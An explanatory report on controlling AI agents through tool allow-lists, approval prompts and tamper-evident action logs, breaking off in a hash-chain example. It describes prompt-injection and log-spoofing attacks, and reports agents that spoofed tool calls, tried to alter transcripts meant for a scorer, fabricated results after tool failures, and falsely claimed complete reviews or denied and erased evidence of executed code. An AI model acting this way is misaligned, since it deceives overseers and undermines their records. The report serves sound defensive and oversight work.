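# Logging and pre-authorising the actions and tools of AI agents

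## What does it mean to log and pre-authorise an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions towards a goal and software carries them out. It might manage a calendar, book a holiday, deploy a new version of a program or pay a bill. Proposals for controlling agents repeatedly call for two duties. The first is to record every consequential action, meaning one whose effect outside the agent is costly, hard to reverse or important to someone's rights, money, safety or data. The second is to let the agent use only tools on a closed list that a responsible person approved beforehand. Most of the thinking behind both duties comes from computer security and is about fifty years old, but it now has to work for programs whose next step nobody has written down in advance.

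### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It affects the world through tools, which are functions outside the model that it can ask software to run, such as a payment service, a database query or a command line. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which the surrounding software first gives the model a description of each available tool. The model then writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and that result can change what the model requests next. A task may take one call or several hundred.

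The model always requests a tool call before the call runs, so the request can be checked first. It is a short piece of structured data, such as the name of a payment tool, an account number and a sum, which a simple program can compare with a rule. An earlier check would have to rely on the model's reasoning, which is long and hard to interpret, and a later one would come after the money had been sent. Surapani and colleagues therefore use the tool call as their basic unit, and argue for a decision at each call instead of one broad grant of trust at the start. They include calls that only read data, since fetching private data also needs someone's permission. The software that makes the decision sits between the agent and the tool and is called the enforcement point.

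The same moment is also a good time to log the call, because software that writes an entry as each call passes does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did and why. OpenAI warned in its 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that a model's after-the-fact justifications are likely to be confabulated. Even the reasoning that a model writes out as it works is sometimes not the reasoning behind its answer.

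A check at this point catches only what passes through it, and it catches little when a single call can trigger many actions. With a general-purpose tool such as a command line, the enforcement point may register only one permitted call to run a script, even though the script deletes a thousand files.

### The two duties

Stated as rules, the duties are short:

- **Closed list.** The agent may call only the tools that a responsible person has approved in advance, and the enforcement point refuses every other call.
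- **Action log.** For every consequential action, software automatically records, in order of time, what the agent requested, what the rules permitted and what happened.

The closed list prevents actions that the agent has no tool to carry out. If an agent that answers customers' questions has no payment tool and no general-purpose tool that could stand in for one, a misreading or a malicious email cannot make it send money. But the list doesn't control how the agent uses a permitted tool, so once the payment tool is on it, the list alone doesn't prevent a payment to the wrong account.

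A log lets people detect that something went wrong, attribute it to a particular agent, rule or person, and repair the damage where possible, but it doesn't stop the action as it happens. The owner of deleted files can use the log to see what to restore, provided a backup exists. If an agent leaks a medical file, the hospital can find out from the log whom to notify, but it can't undo the leak. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* concluded that a ledger of actions is less burdensome than human approval and can cover far more actions without slowing the agent, but that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval first.

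Pre-authorisation can cover a whole class of actions, as a closed list does, or a single action. For a single action, the software pauses before running it and shows a person an approval prompt, where they can allow or refuse it.

Both duties also depend on the distinction between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined the two separately in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They used *principal* for the entity that receives permissions, and called it the unit of accountability. An agent can easily be authenticated without being authorised. A bank can be certain that a request came from a firm's accounts agent and still not know whether the clerk who started the task had the right to spend the money. Surapani and colleagues write that an agent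 may hold a valid credential but lack the authority for a specific request, because several parties stand between the original person and the final tool: the organisation that configured the agent, the agent itself, and perhaps further agents that it started.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing as separate problems. It also raises the difficult question of how to give an agent only the access its task needs when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require.

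### One invoice from start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. The finance director has approved three tools: one to read the invoice inbox, one to look up purchase orders and one to request payments. She has also barred the agent from requesting any payment above £10,000 and required a person to approve any payment above £1,000. An invoice for £4,800 arrives from a timber supplier.

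1. The model reads the invoice and calls the purchase-order tool. The enforcement point finds the tool on the list, runs the query and returns the result, which shows that the firm did order £4,800 of timber. The log gains an entry for the call and the result.
2. The model emits a payment call with the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice number. No money has moved.
3. The enforcement point establishes which agent is asking and which employee it is working for (authentication). Then it checks that the payment tool is on the list, that this agent may pay this supplier at this account, and that the sum falls below the ceiling (authorisation). The log records the request and the outcome of the checks.
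4. Since the amount exceeds £1,000, the software holds the call and sends an approval prompt to the accounts manager, with the payee, the account, the sum and the matching order. She allows it, and the log records her name, her decision and the time.
5. The enforcement point sends the payment to the bank, using a credential that the model never holds. The bank returns a confirmation number, which goes into the log and back to the model. The model reports that the firm has paid the invoice.

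If the model had tried to use a tool that registers new suppliers at step 2, the enforcement point would have blocked it, and the log entry for the blocked request might have been the first sign of trouble. If the connection to the bank had failed at step 5, the log would show an approved request with no confirmation, and a clerk would know to ring the bank before trying again. If the supplier complains a month later that the money never came, the entries help to establish whether the model copied the account number wrongly, the rule did not compare it with the supplier's file, or the manager approved the payment without looking.

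The call that runs at step 5 must be exactly the one the manager saw at step 4. If the model can still change the account number after she clicks, the system could run a call she never approved.

### Where the principles come from

The enforcement point descends from the *reference monitor*, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the study assumed that some of them would write programs to get at secrets. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, a reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The concept assumed that the system had already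 positively identified every user.

Anderson applied the requirements to the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time. Most of its operating system ran with the memory checks suspended, so the checks did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to test completely. A large language model is even harder to test completely, which is a strong reason to put the check in plain code outside the model rather than rely on written instructions to the model. Anderson also thought that existing machines could support a reasonably secure system if users could only run set queries, but not if users were free to write their own programs. The same distinction applies to agents, because a command line lets an agent write its own programs and a payment tool with fixed arguments does not.

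Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, three of which apply directly to logging and pre-authorisation. *Least privilege* means every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit after a misuse.

The next principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to refuse access by default and require a reason for each permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a necessary tool off a list of permitted tools, the agent fails at its task and somebody soon notices, whereas a dangerous tool left off a list of forbidden ones stays available and may go unnoticed. The argument is stronger now that there are too many tools for anyone to keep a reliable list of the dangerous ones. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that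 developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier permission, because the authority may have changed since. An "always allow" button on an approval prompt stores a permission for reuse in this way.

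They also wrote that recording a break-in can sometimes substitute for preventing it. If a flimsy cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, a thief can still get at the contents, but the damage will show. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, since a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. Proposals for agents therefore specify a tamper-evident log, in which later changes leave a detectable trace.

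A program can satisfy every check and still do harm. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, gave the standard example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs into machine code) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

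The compiler was a genuine program, and the rules allowed what it did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having both the company's permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a token for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the bills without already having access to them.

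An agent that reads documents from outside is in much the same position as that compiler. A fraudster might plant a line in the timber supplier's invoice saying that the bank details have changed. The fraudster has no authority to make the firm's payments, but the agent does, and the model receives the firm's instructions and the fraudster's line as text in the same input. This attack is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant of the confused deputy, and so as a way round authorisation, whereas much of the earlier work treated it as a weakness of the model. Their framing suggests checking the account number against the supplier's file, which stops the fraud whether or not the model follows the planted line.

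### The first proposals for AI agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* applied much of this to agents built on language models. OpenAI proposed that a person should approve decisions too important to delegate, such as a large irreversible financial transaction, and that some actions, such as controlling weapons, might be prohibited altogether. Agents could also "time out" until someone reauthorised them. Less consequential actions would be recorded in a ledger, which a second AI system could review if entries came too fast for a person to read. An identifier for each agent would let others trace harm back to its user.

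OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in these practices in its paper. A user who must approve many decisions has less time to consider each one. An agent that cannot take a forbidden action might send an email, which the rules allow, to persuade a person to take it instead. An instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitoring system that reads the same text. OpenAI left many of these problems as open questions and warned that its practices would not fully mitigate the risks of even the systems then in use.

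*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on what regulators and the public can find out. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get it. An agent without a person in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Other harms build up slowly. Bias in a hiring agent, for example, may only become apparent across many decisions or many companies, so detecting it requires tracking over a long period.

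Chan and colleagues also pointed out that each party sees a different part of an agent's activity. The company that runs an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool. In the invoice example, the bank could confirm the payment but would not know what the purchase-order search returned. Fuller records would help, but they raise problems of privacy and concentrated power, so Chan and colleagues called for further study rather than immediate adoption.

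The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on agents that lists auditability as one of ten principles. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The report makes agent developers responsible for building logs that capture tool calls, their results and the agent's reasoning, and makes the organisations that deploy agents responsible for protecting those logs and using them when something goes wrong.

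## Which actions are consequential?

Someone has to decide which actions the log must cover and which are important enough to interrupt a person for approval. If the threshold for approval is too low, the furniture maker's accounts manager gets a prompt every time the agent opens an invoice, but if it is too high, she may not learn of a new contract until the supplier delivers the goods.

### The tests in use

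The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is written for organisations that deploy agents and defines risk by the severity and likelihood of harm. Severity depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and how easy its changes are to reverse. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and its exposure to untrusted content.

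Most of these factors describe an agent and its job, so they help more in deciding whether to deploy it than in judging a single call. For single calls, IMDA suggests that a person approve actions that are high-stakes (including any that may create legal liability), irreversible, or unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length. Users can add their own limits, for example on the price of a purchase.

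An unlikely but severe loss can matter more than a likely but small one with the same expected cost. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £50,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of losing £50 both have an expected cost of £5, but a small firm can absorb many £50 losses and might not survive losing £50,000. Likelihood is also hard to estimate for a new agent. Approval rules therefore tend to rely on severity and reversibility, which people can judge from the action itself.

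An action can be hard to reverse even when the software can undo it. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers obligations, as a contract or a sale does. If a clerk deletes an order from the firm's database, the customer still has a right to the goods. Effects on outsiders matter partly because undoing them usually takes the other party's consent, and partly because outsiders never agreed to deal with an agent and can't inspect its controls. Some actions are serious mainly because they affect someone's rights. In one of IMDA's case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to people, although its software could presumably reverse either decision easily.

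Dayos, a business software company, turned tests like these into a working scheme for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- **Tier 1**, 60% of requests, includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for it confirms, with no engineer involved.
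- **Tier 2**, 30%, includes repairs to connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer must approve the fix.
- **Tier 3**, 10%, includes security changes and releases of new software to live systems. The agent does not touch these.

Dayos justifies the first tier by saying that every action in it is reversible. Granting an access request seems only partly reversible, because an administrator can withdraw access but can't make someone forget a file they have already read. The case study reports the licence fees saved but not how often the agent made mistakes, so it shows that such a scheme is practical but not that it assigns actions to the right tiers.

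### Why the tool's name does not settle the matter

The same email tool can remind a customer about an appointment or accept a supplier's contract. Both calls have the same name and fields, and only the text differs. An enforcement point can easily check a payment against a £1,000 limit, but a simple rule can't reliably detect whether a sentence accepts an offer, because that depends on its meaning. One way round this is to give the agent a separate reminder tool with fixed wording and require approval for any email that the model composes freely.

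Tencent ran into a similar problem with CodeBuddy, its coding agent. As IMDA describes it, a developer may give standing approval to a command that downloads a page of documentation, and a later command may begin the same way but add an instruction that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it matches a pattern the developer has already approved.

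The consequences of a call also depend on what else the agent can do. A search of someone's inbox changes nothing, but it puts private text into the model's input, and a later call can send that text out. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber security agencies of five countries describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent. The agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, so the attacker can use the tool to alter contracts and approve payments.

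### Who attaches the label

OpenAI lets the builder of a GPT Action decide which operations are consequential. GPT Actions let a customised version of ChatGPT call outside services, and OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a "consequential" flag that the builder can set for each operation. If the flag is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every call and offers no "always allow" button. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the button. If the builder sets no flag, ChatGPT treats GET requests, which fetch data, as not consequential and all other requests as consequential.

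This default is sensible but crude. It treats fetching a medical record as inconsequential. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room, yet its sample code gives the same label to updating a to-do list. Builders also have a reason to label actions inconsequential, because confirmation prompts annoy their users. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one builder set the flag to false on a request that sends data and reported that it worked. OpenAI is now phasing out the scheme. Its *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs, and custom actions don't transfer automatically to the plugins that replace them.

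The Model Context Protocol has four labels, which the author of a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents) may attach to each tool:

- *read-only*: the tool does not change anything;
- *destructive*: its changes may delete or overwrite, as opposed to only adding;
- *idempotent*: repeating the call with the same arguments is safe;
- *open-world*: the tool deals with outside parties or content.

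An unlabelled tool is treated as one that can make changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Deleting a named file is destructive but idempotent, because repeating it has no further effect. A payment tool may be neither, so retrying after a lost connection could pay twice. None of the four labels covers whether an action is irreversible or legally binding. An author could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending an email only adds a message, even if that message accepts a contract.

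The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the client, the software on the agent's side, to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, according to the post, most clients trust any server the user has installed, and many servers don't provide labels.

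Believing an untrusted tool's label is safer when the label is "destructive" than when it is "read-only". A false "destructive" label leads at most to an unnecessary prompt, but the user could lose files if a "read-only" label is false.

IMDA's framework leaves the decision to the organisation that deploys the agent, which knows what is at stake but may know less than the builder about what the tool does. It seems right for the deployer to make the final decision, using the builder's labels as evidence.

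### Eight actions and two hard cases

The table applies the tests to a firm like the furniture maker. The entries are judgements, and several would be different for a hospital or a bank.

| Action | Reversibility | Outside effect | Log it? | Require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Nothing to reverse | None | Brief entry | No |
| Search the firm's private email | Nothing to reverse, but the model now has the text | None until a later call sends the text out | Yes, without the messages' text | No, but restrict later calls |
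| Edit a draft that has a version history | Easy | None | Brief entry | No |
| Email a customer a standard reminder | None once sent | Slight | Yes | No, if the wording is fixed |
| Accept a supplier's contract by email | Needs the supplier's consent | Legal obligation | Yes, with the full text | Yes |
| Pay a supplier £4,800 | Depends on the bank or the supplier | Money leaves the firm | Yes | Yes, above the firm's limit |
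| Give a colleague access to payroll files | Easy for the access, impossible for what she has read | Possible harm to staff privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Delete customer records that have no backup | None | Customers may lose orders or refunds | Yes | Yes, or forbid it |

Deleting old log files is harder to classify. Administrators do it routinely to save space, and it has no direct effect on outsiders. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write across the whole file system, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. This deletion is consequential because it destroys evidence, but whether deleting a log does so depends on who asked and whether another copy exists. A firm could reasonably require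 someone other than the requester to approve any action that alters its logs or security controls.

The second hard case is a step that looks harmless but is part of a harmful sequence. Suppose a planted line in an invoice tells the agent to find the firm's price list and email it to a "new auditor". The agent reads an invoice, searches some files and sends an email, all of which are routine actions. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this attack possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. According to the Model Context Protocol post, researchers demonstrated the attack using a calendar tool, a tool for running code and instructions hidden in a Google Calendar event.

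Checking the last step before data leaves makes more sense than requiring approval for every search, which would interrupt people constantly and still leave them guessing what the agent would do with the results. One proposal quoted in the post is to treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and from then on to block any call that could send data out, or require a person's approval for it. But an agent answering customers' emails reads untrusted content in every session, so every reply would need approval. A firm could exempt replies that go only to the original sender and contain nothing from private files, but its software would then have to track where each piece of text came from. A separate problem is that many small actions can add up to a large one, even though each may be harmless in context.

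### How many tools can act

Surapani and colleagues take their count of 177,436 agent tools from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a census by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one user's star. He added a registry called Smithery and checked two well-known lists of servers, which produced 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates and unstarred projects, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code. The descriptions of the remaining 19,388 servers listed the 177,436 tools.

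The same model then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or computer. They made up only 36% of the tools that developers had published, so the growth was in what people installed. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers, counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, and couldn't observe whether agents called those tools. He cautions that the data may mostly reflect developers trying tools out.

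The 65% is also not the share of consequential actions, because editing a text file counts as action while reading a patient's file counts as perception. Stein estimated stakes separately, using a US government survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was an exception, and the number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the survey ratings apply to whole jobs, not individual steps, and many of the medical tools process images and can't authorise a prescription. Stein acknowledges that his method can't classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, which made up half of downloads by the end of the study period.

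### Log every call, or only those above a threshold?

If labels are unreliable and harm can come from a sequence of actions, there is a good case for logging everything. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA tells organisations to ensure that all agent actions are logged and attributable. The Model Context Protocol specification likewise recommends that clients log tool use for audit, with no exemption for reads. If only actions above a threshold are logged, a dangerous tool wrongly labelled harmless leaves no entry. A threshold may also exclude early warnings. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and repeated failed calls, which could fall below the threshold because they need not have any effect outside the agent.

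The argument for a threshold is that logging everything creates problems of its own. A complete log puts all the private data the agent accessed in one place, and it can also show what each employee did all day. IMDA warns that multi-agent systems, which pass context and intermediate results between agents, are more likely to log sensitive data unintentionally. Someone looking for one bad payment may also have to search through thousands of routine reads.

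The volume of records is fairly manageable because nobody has to read everything the software logs. Dayos records the agent's reasoning for every Tier 1 action, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Privacy is a harder problem. The software can omit the contents of a call and keep only the tool, the time, the person responsible and the outcome, but even that may reveal that a manager's agent opened one employee's sickness records late at night. Omitting the contents also removes information that an investigator tracing a leak will want.

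Logging every change and every read of private data, but nothing else, would capture the search and the email in the price-list example. It could still miss the start of an attack, because planted instructions can sit on a public web page that the agent had no reason to treat as sensitive. A brief entry for every call, with full contents only above a threshold, would at least show that the agent visited the page.

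## What should a log record, and how can it be trusted?

The people who read a log entry usually didn't see the agent act, and may read the entry months later during a dispute. An auditor who asks why £4,800 left the furniture maker's account needs to know who started the task, what the agent requested, which rule allowed the request, who approved it and what the bank did. She also needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed the entry since it was written.

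### The fields of an entry

The table gives a full record of the payment to the timber supplier, with invented names and numbers.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Record of the timber payment |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | Is any entry missing? | 20417 |
| Time | When did each step happen? | 5 October 2026: requested 10:02:11, approved 10:09:40, sent 10:09:41, confirmed 10:09:43 |
| Person | On whose behalf did the agent act? | J. Mistry, accounts clerk |
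| Task | What had that person asked for? | "Process this week's supplier invoices" |
| Agent | Which agent and which model made the request? | Invoice agent 3.2, with the model's version |
| Parent agent | Did another agent start this one? | None |
| Tool | Which tool ran, and in which version? | Payment request tool 1.8 |
| Sources | What had the agent read beforehand? | Invoice 2291, purchase order 1170 |
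| Arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | Northwood Timber, account ending 4471, £4,800.00, invoice 2291 |
| Rule | Which rule applied, and with what outcome? | Payments policy, version 12: tool listed, payee and account known, sum under £10,000, approval needed above £1,000 |
| Approval | Who decided, and what did they see? | R. Okafor, accounts manager, allowed it after seeing the payee, account, sum and matching order |
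| Call as run | Did the approved call run unchanged? | Same as the arguments above |
| Result | What happened? | Completed, bank confirmation 88-20519 |

Published schemas broadly agree on these fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups its fields under eight headings: the proposed action, the rule check, the human approval, the call that ran, its effects, the content the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a security checklist from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance for software developers, requires the approver's identity, the time, the parameters and the outcome for security-critical actions. AI logs had no agreed format when Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* appeared, and the two standards it listed were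 still drafts.

The log records the version numbers of the rule and the tool because the firm may have changed either by the time a complaint arrives. It records the arguments both as requested and as run because any difference would show that the call changed after the manager approved it.

The parent-agent field records who passed authority to whom, and the source field records where the content came from. Surapani and colleagues keep these two records separate. The first is easy to lose when several agents share a task. If a purchasing agent asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier, the purchasing agent's log contains the reason for the payment and the invoice agent's log contains the payment itself. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the general problem that no single log captures all of a decision spread over several agents. The sample audit event in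 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore has one identifier for the whole workflow, one for the current step and one for the step that started it, so that an investigator can follow the chain back to the beginning. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, extends the same idea to people. It says that approvals and tool calls must each be auditable, and that the log must link what the user wanted to what the system did.

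How many more fields a firm needs depends on the questions it expects to face. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a bare log, which records only that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the rules permitted it. He lists four yes-or-no questions that such a log can't settle:

- Did protected data leave the organisation?
- Could a person have intervened in time?
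- Did information from a restricted source reach someone who was not allowed to have it?
- Was the authority behind the action still valid when the agent used it?

In his main example, one agent reads confidential files about a pending deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. The rules permit both actions, so there is a breach only if information from the files ended up in a message. To establish that, the log must label the source as confidential and the recipient as forbidden, and link the reading to the sending.

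Janssen's argument follows almost directly from his definitions, since a question can't be answered from a record that omits the facts it depends on. He has planned an experiment with expert panels but reports no results. It is still sensible to design a log by writing down the questions first, then checking that it has the fields each one needs. The link between source and message will often be the hardest to supply, because summarising can destroy the trail, as Janssen notes, and agents constantly summarise what they read.

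### Refused and failed calls

A log should include refused calls, even though they change nothing outside the agent. A refusal may be the only trace of an attack, as with the blocked attempt to register a new supplier. Refusals also show that the checks are running. An auditor who finds none in a year has reason to ask whether the agent behaved well or somebody switched the rule off, but only if the log would have recorded them.

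The log should include failed calls because people and agents tend to retry them. Resending a payment is safe if the bank refused it but could pay twice if the connection dropped, so the log should record "failed" and "outcome unknown" as separate results.

A failed call needs an explicit failure status both in the log and in the message returned to the agent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents responded dishonestly to a tool failure between 10% and 25% of the time, depending on the prompt, either by making up a result or by giving a false excuse for not having one. By far the biggest influence was whether the tool's response explicitly signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

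The timing of each entry also matters, because the software can't finish the record above until the bank replies. If it writes nothing before then and crashes just after sending the money, the log will have no entry for the payment. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design that writes one entry before the action, another after it and a separate one if there is an error. A request with no matching result then shows that the payment's outcome is unknown. A firm could also block all payments while the log is unavailable, although it would probably still let the agent read invoices.

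### Who writes the log

The enforcement point should write the log, and the agent should have no way to change it. An attacker who hijacks an agent through a planted instruction gains whatever access the agent has, including any access to the log. Agents have also tampered with records of their own work. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, some agents expected a scoring system to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to alter them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR that found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

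A model writes much of its own transcript, so the transcript can contain spoofed calls. The enforcement point logs a call only when a real one reaches it, so an investigator can check for spoofed calls by looking for any that appear in the transcript but not in the log.

Even without a "write to log" tool, an agent with a command line might edit the log as an ordinary file if it is on the same machine. The enforcement point should therefore send entries to a separate machine that accepts new ones but doesn't let the sender change old ones. It can also sign each entry with a cryptographic key so that others can check who produced it. Help Net Security's article recommends keeping that key outside the agent's trust boundary, because an agent that could use the key could sign false entries.

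Even then, the agent and the outsiders it deals with control some of the text in the log. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists the distortion of logs by attacker-controlled content among the risks of such agents. For example, a fraudster could put a line break in the payee's name on an invoice, followed by text that looks like a new entry recording the finance director's approval. In a plain-text log, a hurried reader might believe it. Storing each argument as a separate data field prevents this trick, but a firm that uses a language model to review its logs must also guard against instructions planted in the arguments.

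### Events and the model's explanations

The enforcement point records events, such as a payment that ran at 10:09. The model's account of what it did or why, for example that it checked every invoice or that it paid because the order matched, is a claim, and recent tests give good reason not to treat such claims as evidence.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents accurately report what they have done. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly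 claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The combined rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying the rates to all agent work, because they designed the jobs to be demanding and simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. But any firm with a proper log can compare what an agent said it did with the calls it made.

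The same problem appears in security tests. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers an attack in which a malicious file has the same name as a software module that a program expects to load, so an ordinary command runs the attacker's code. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although separate logs showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents deleted or overwrote the file that marked the execution, but the file-system logs preserved the evidence. In a booking task in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported a "payment completed" message that no tool had returned. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had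 never seen.

Explanations of why a model acted are harder to check, because a list of tool calls doesn't contain the reason. Researchers usually test them by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for the same model. The 2026 study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the measured rate depends on the method. Even at the higher rate, the model didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers it influenced.

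Similar gaps appear without artificial hints. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and nothing in its reasoning showed that it was overriding the request. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a stricter test for any single step of reasoning, which is to replace the step with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the step did not contribute to it. You can't do this test from a log, because a log contains only one run.

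Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and providers' contracts may prohibit storing it. Yu wants to include it so that a reviewer can see why the agent decided to act, and the IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' conversations, makes a similar case. The most useful compromise is probably to store the reasoning in its own field, labelled as the model's output. Investigators could then treat it as a lead and look for the evidence elsewhere. For example, if the model wrote that the supplier's bank details had changed, they would know to check the invoice for a planted line.

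### Hash chains

Even if the agent can't access the log, a dishonest administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can still edit it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one.

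In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, but a simpler rule shows the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment in pounds and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Fingerprint of the previous entry, stored in this one | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,800 for timber | 0 | 800 |
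| 2 | £350 for varnish | 800 | 950 |
| 3 | £60 for screws | 950 | 710 |

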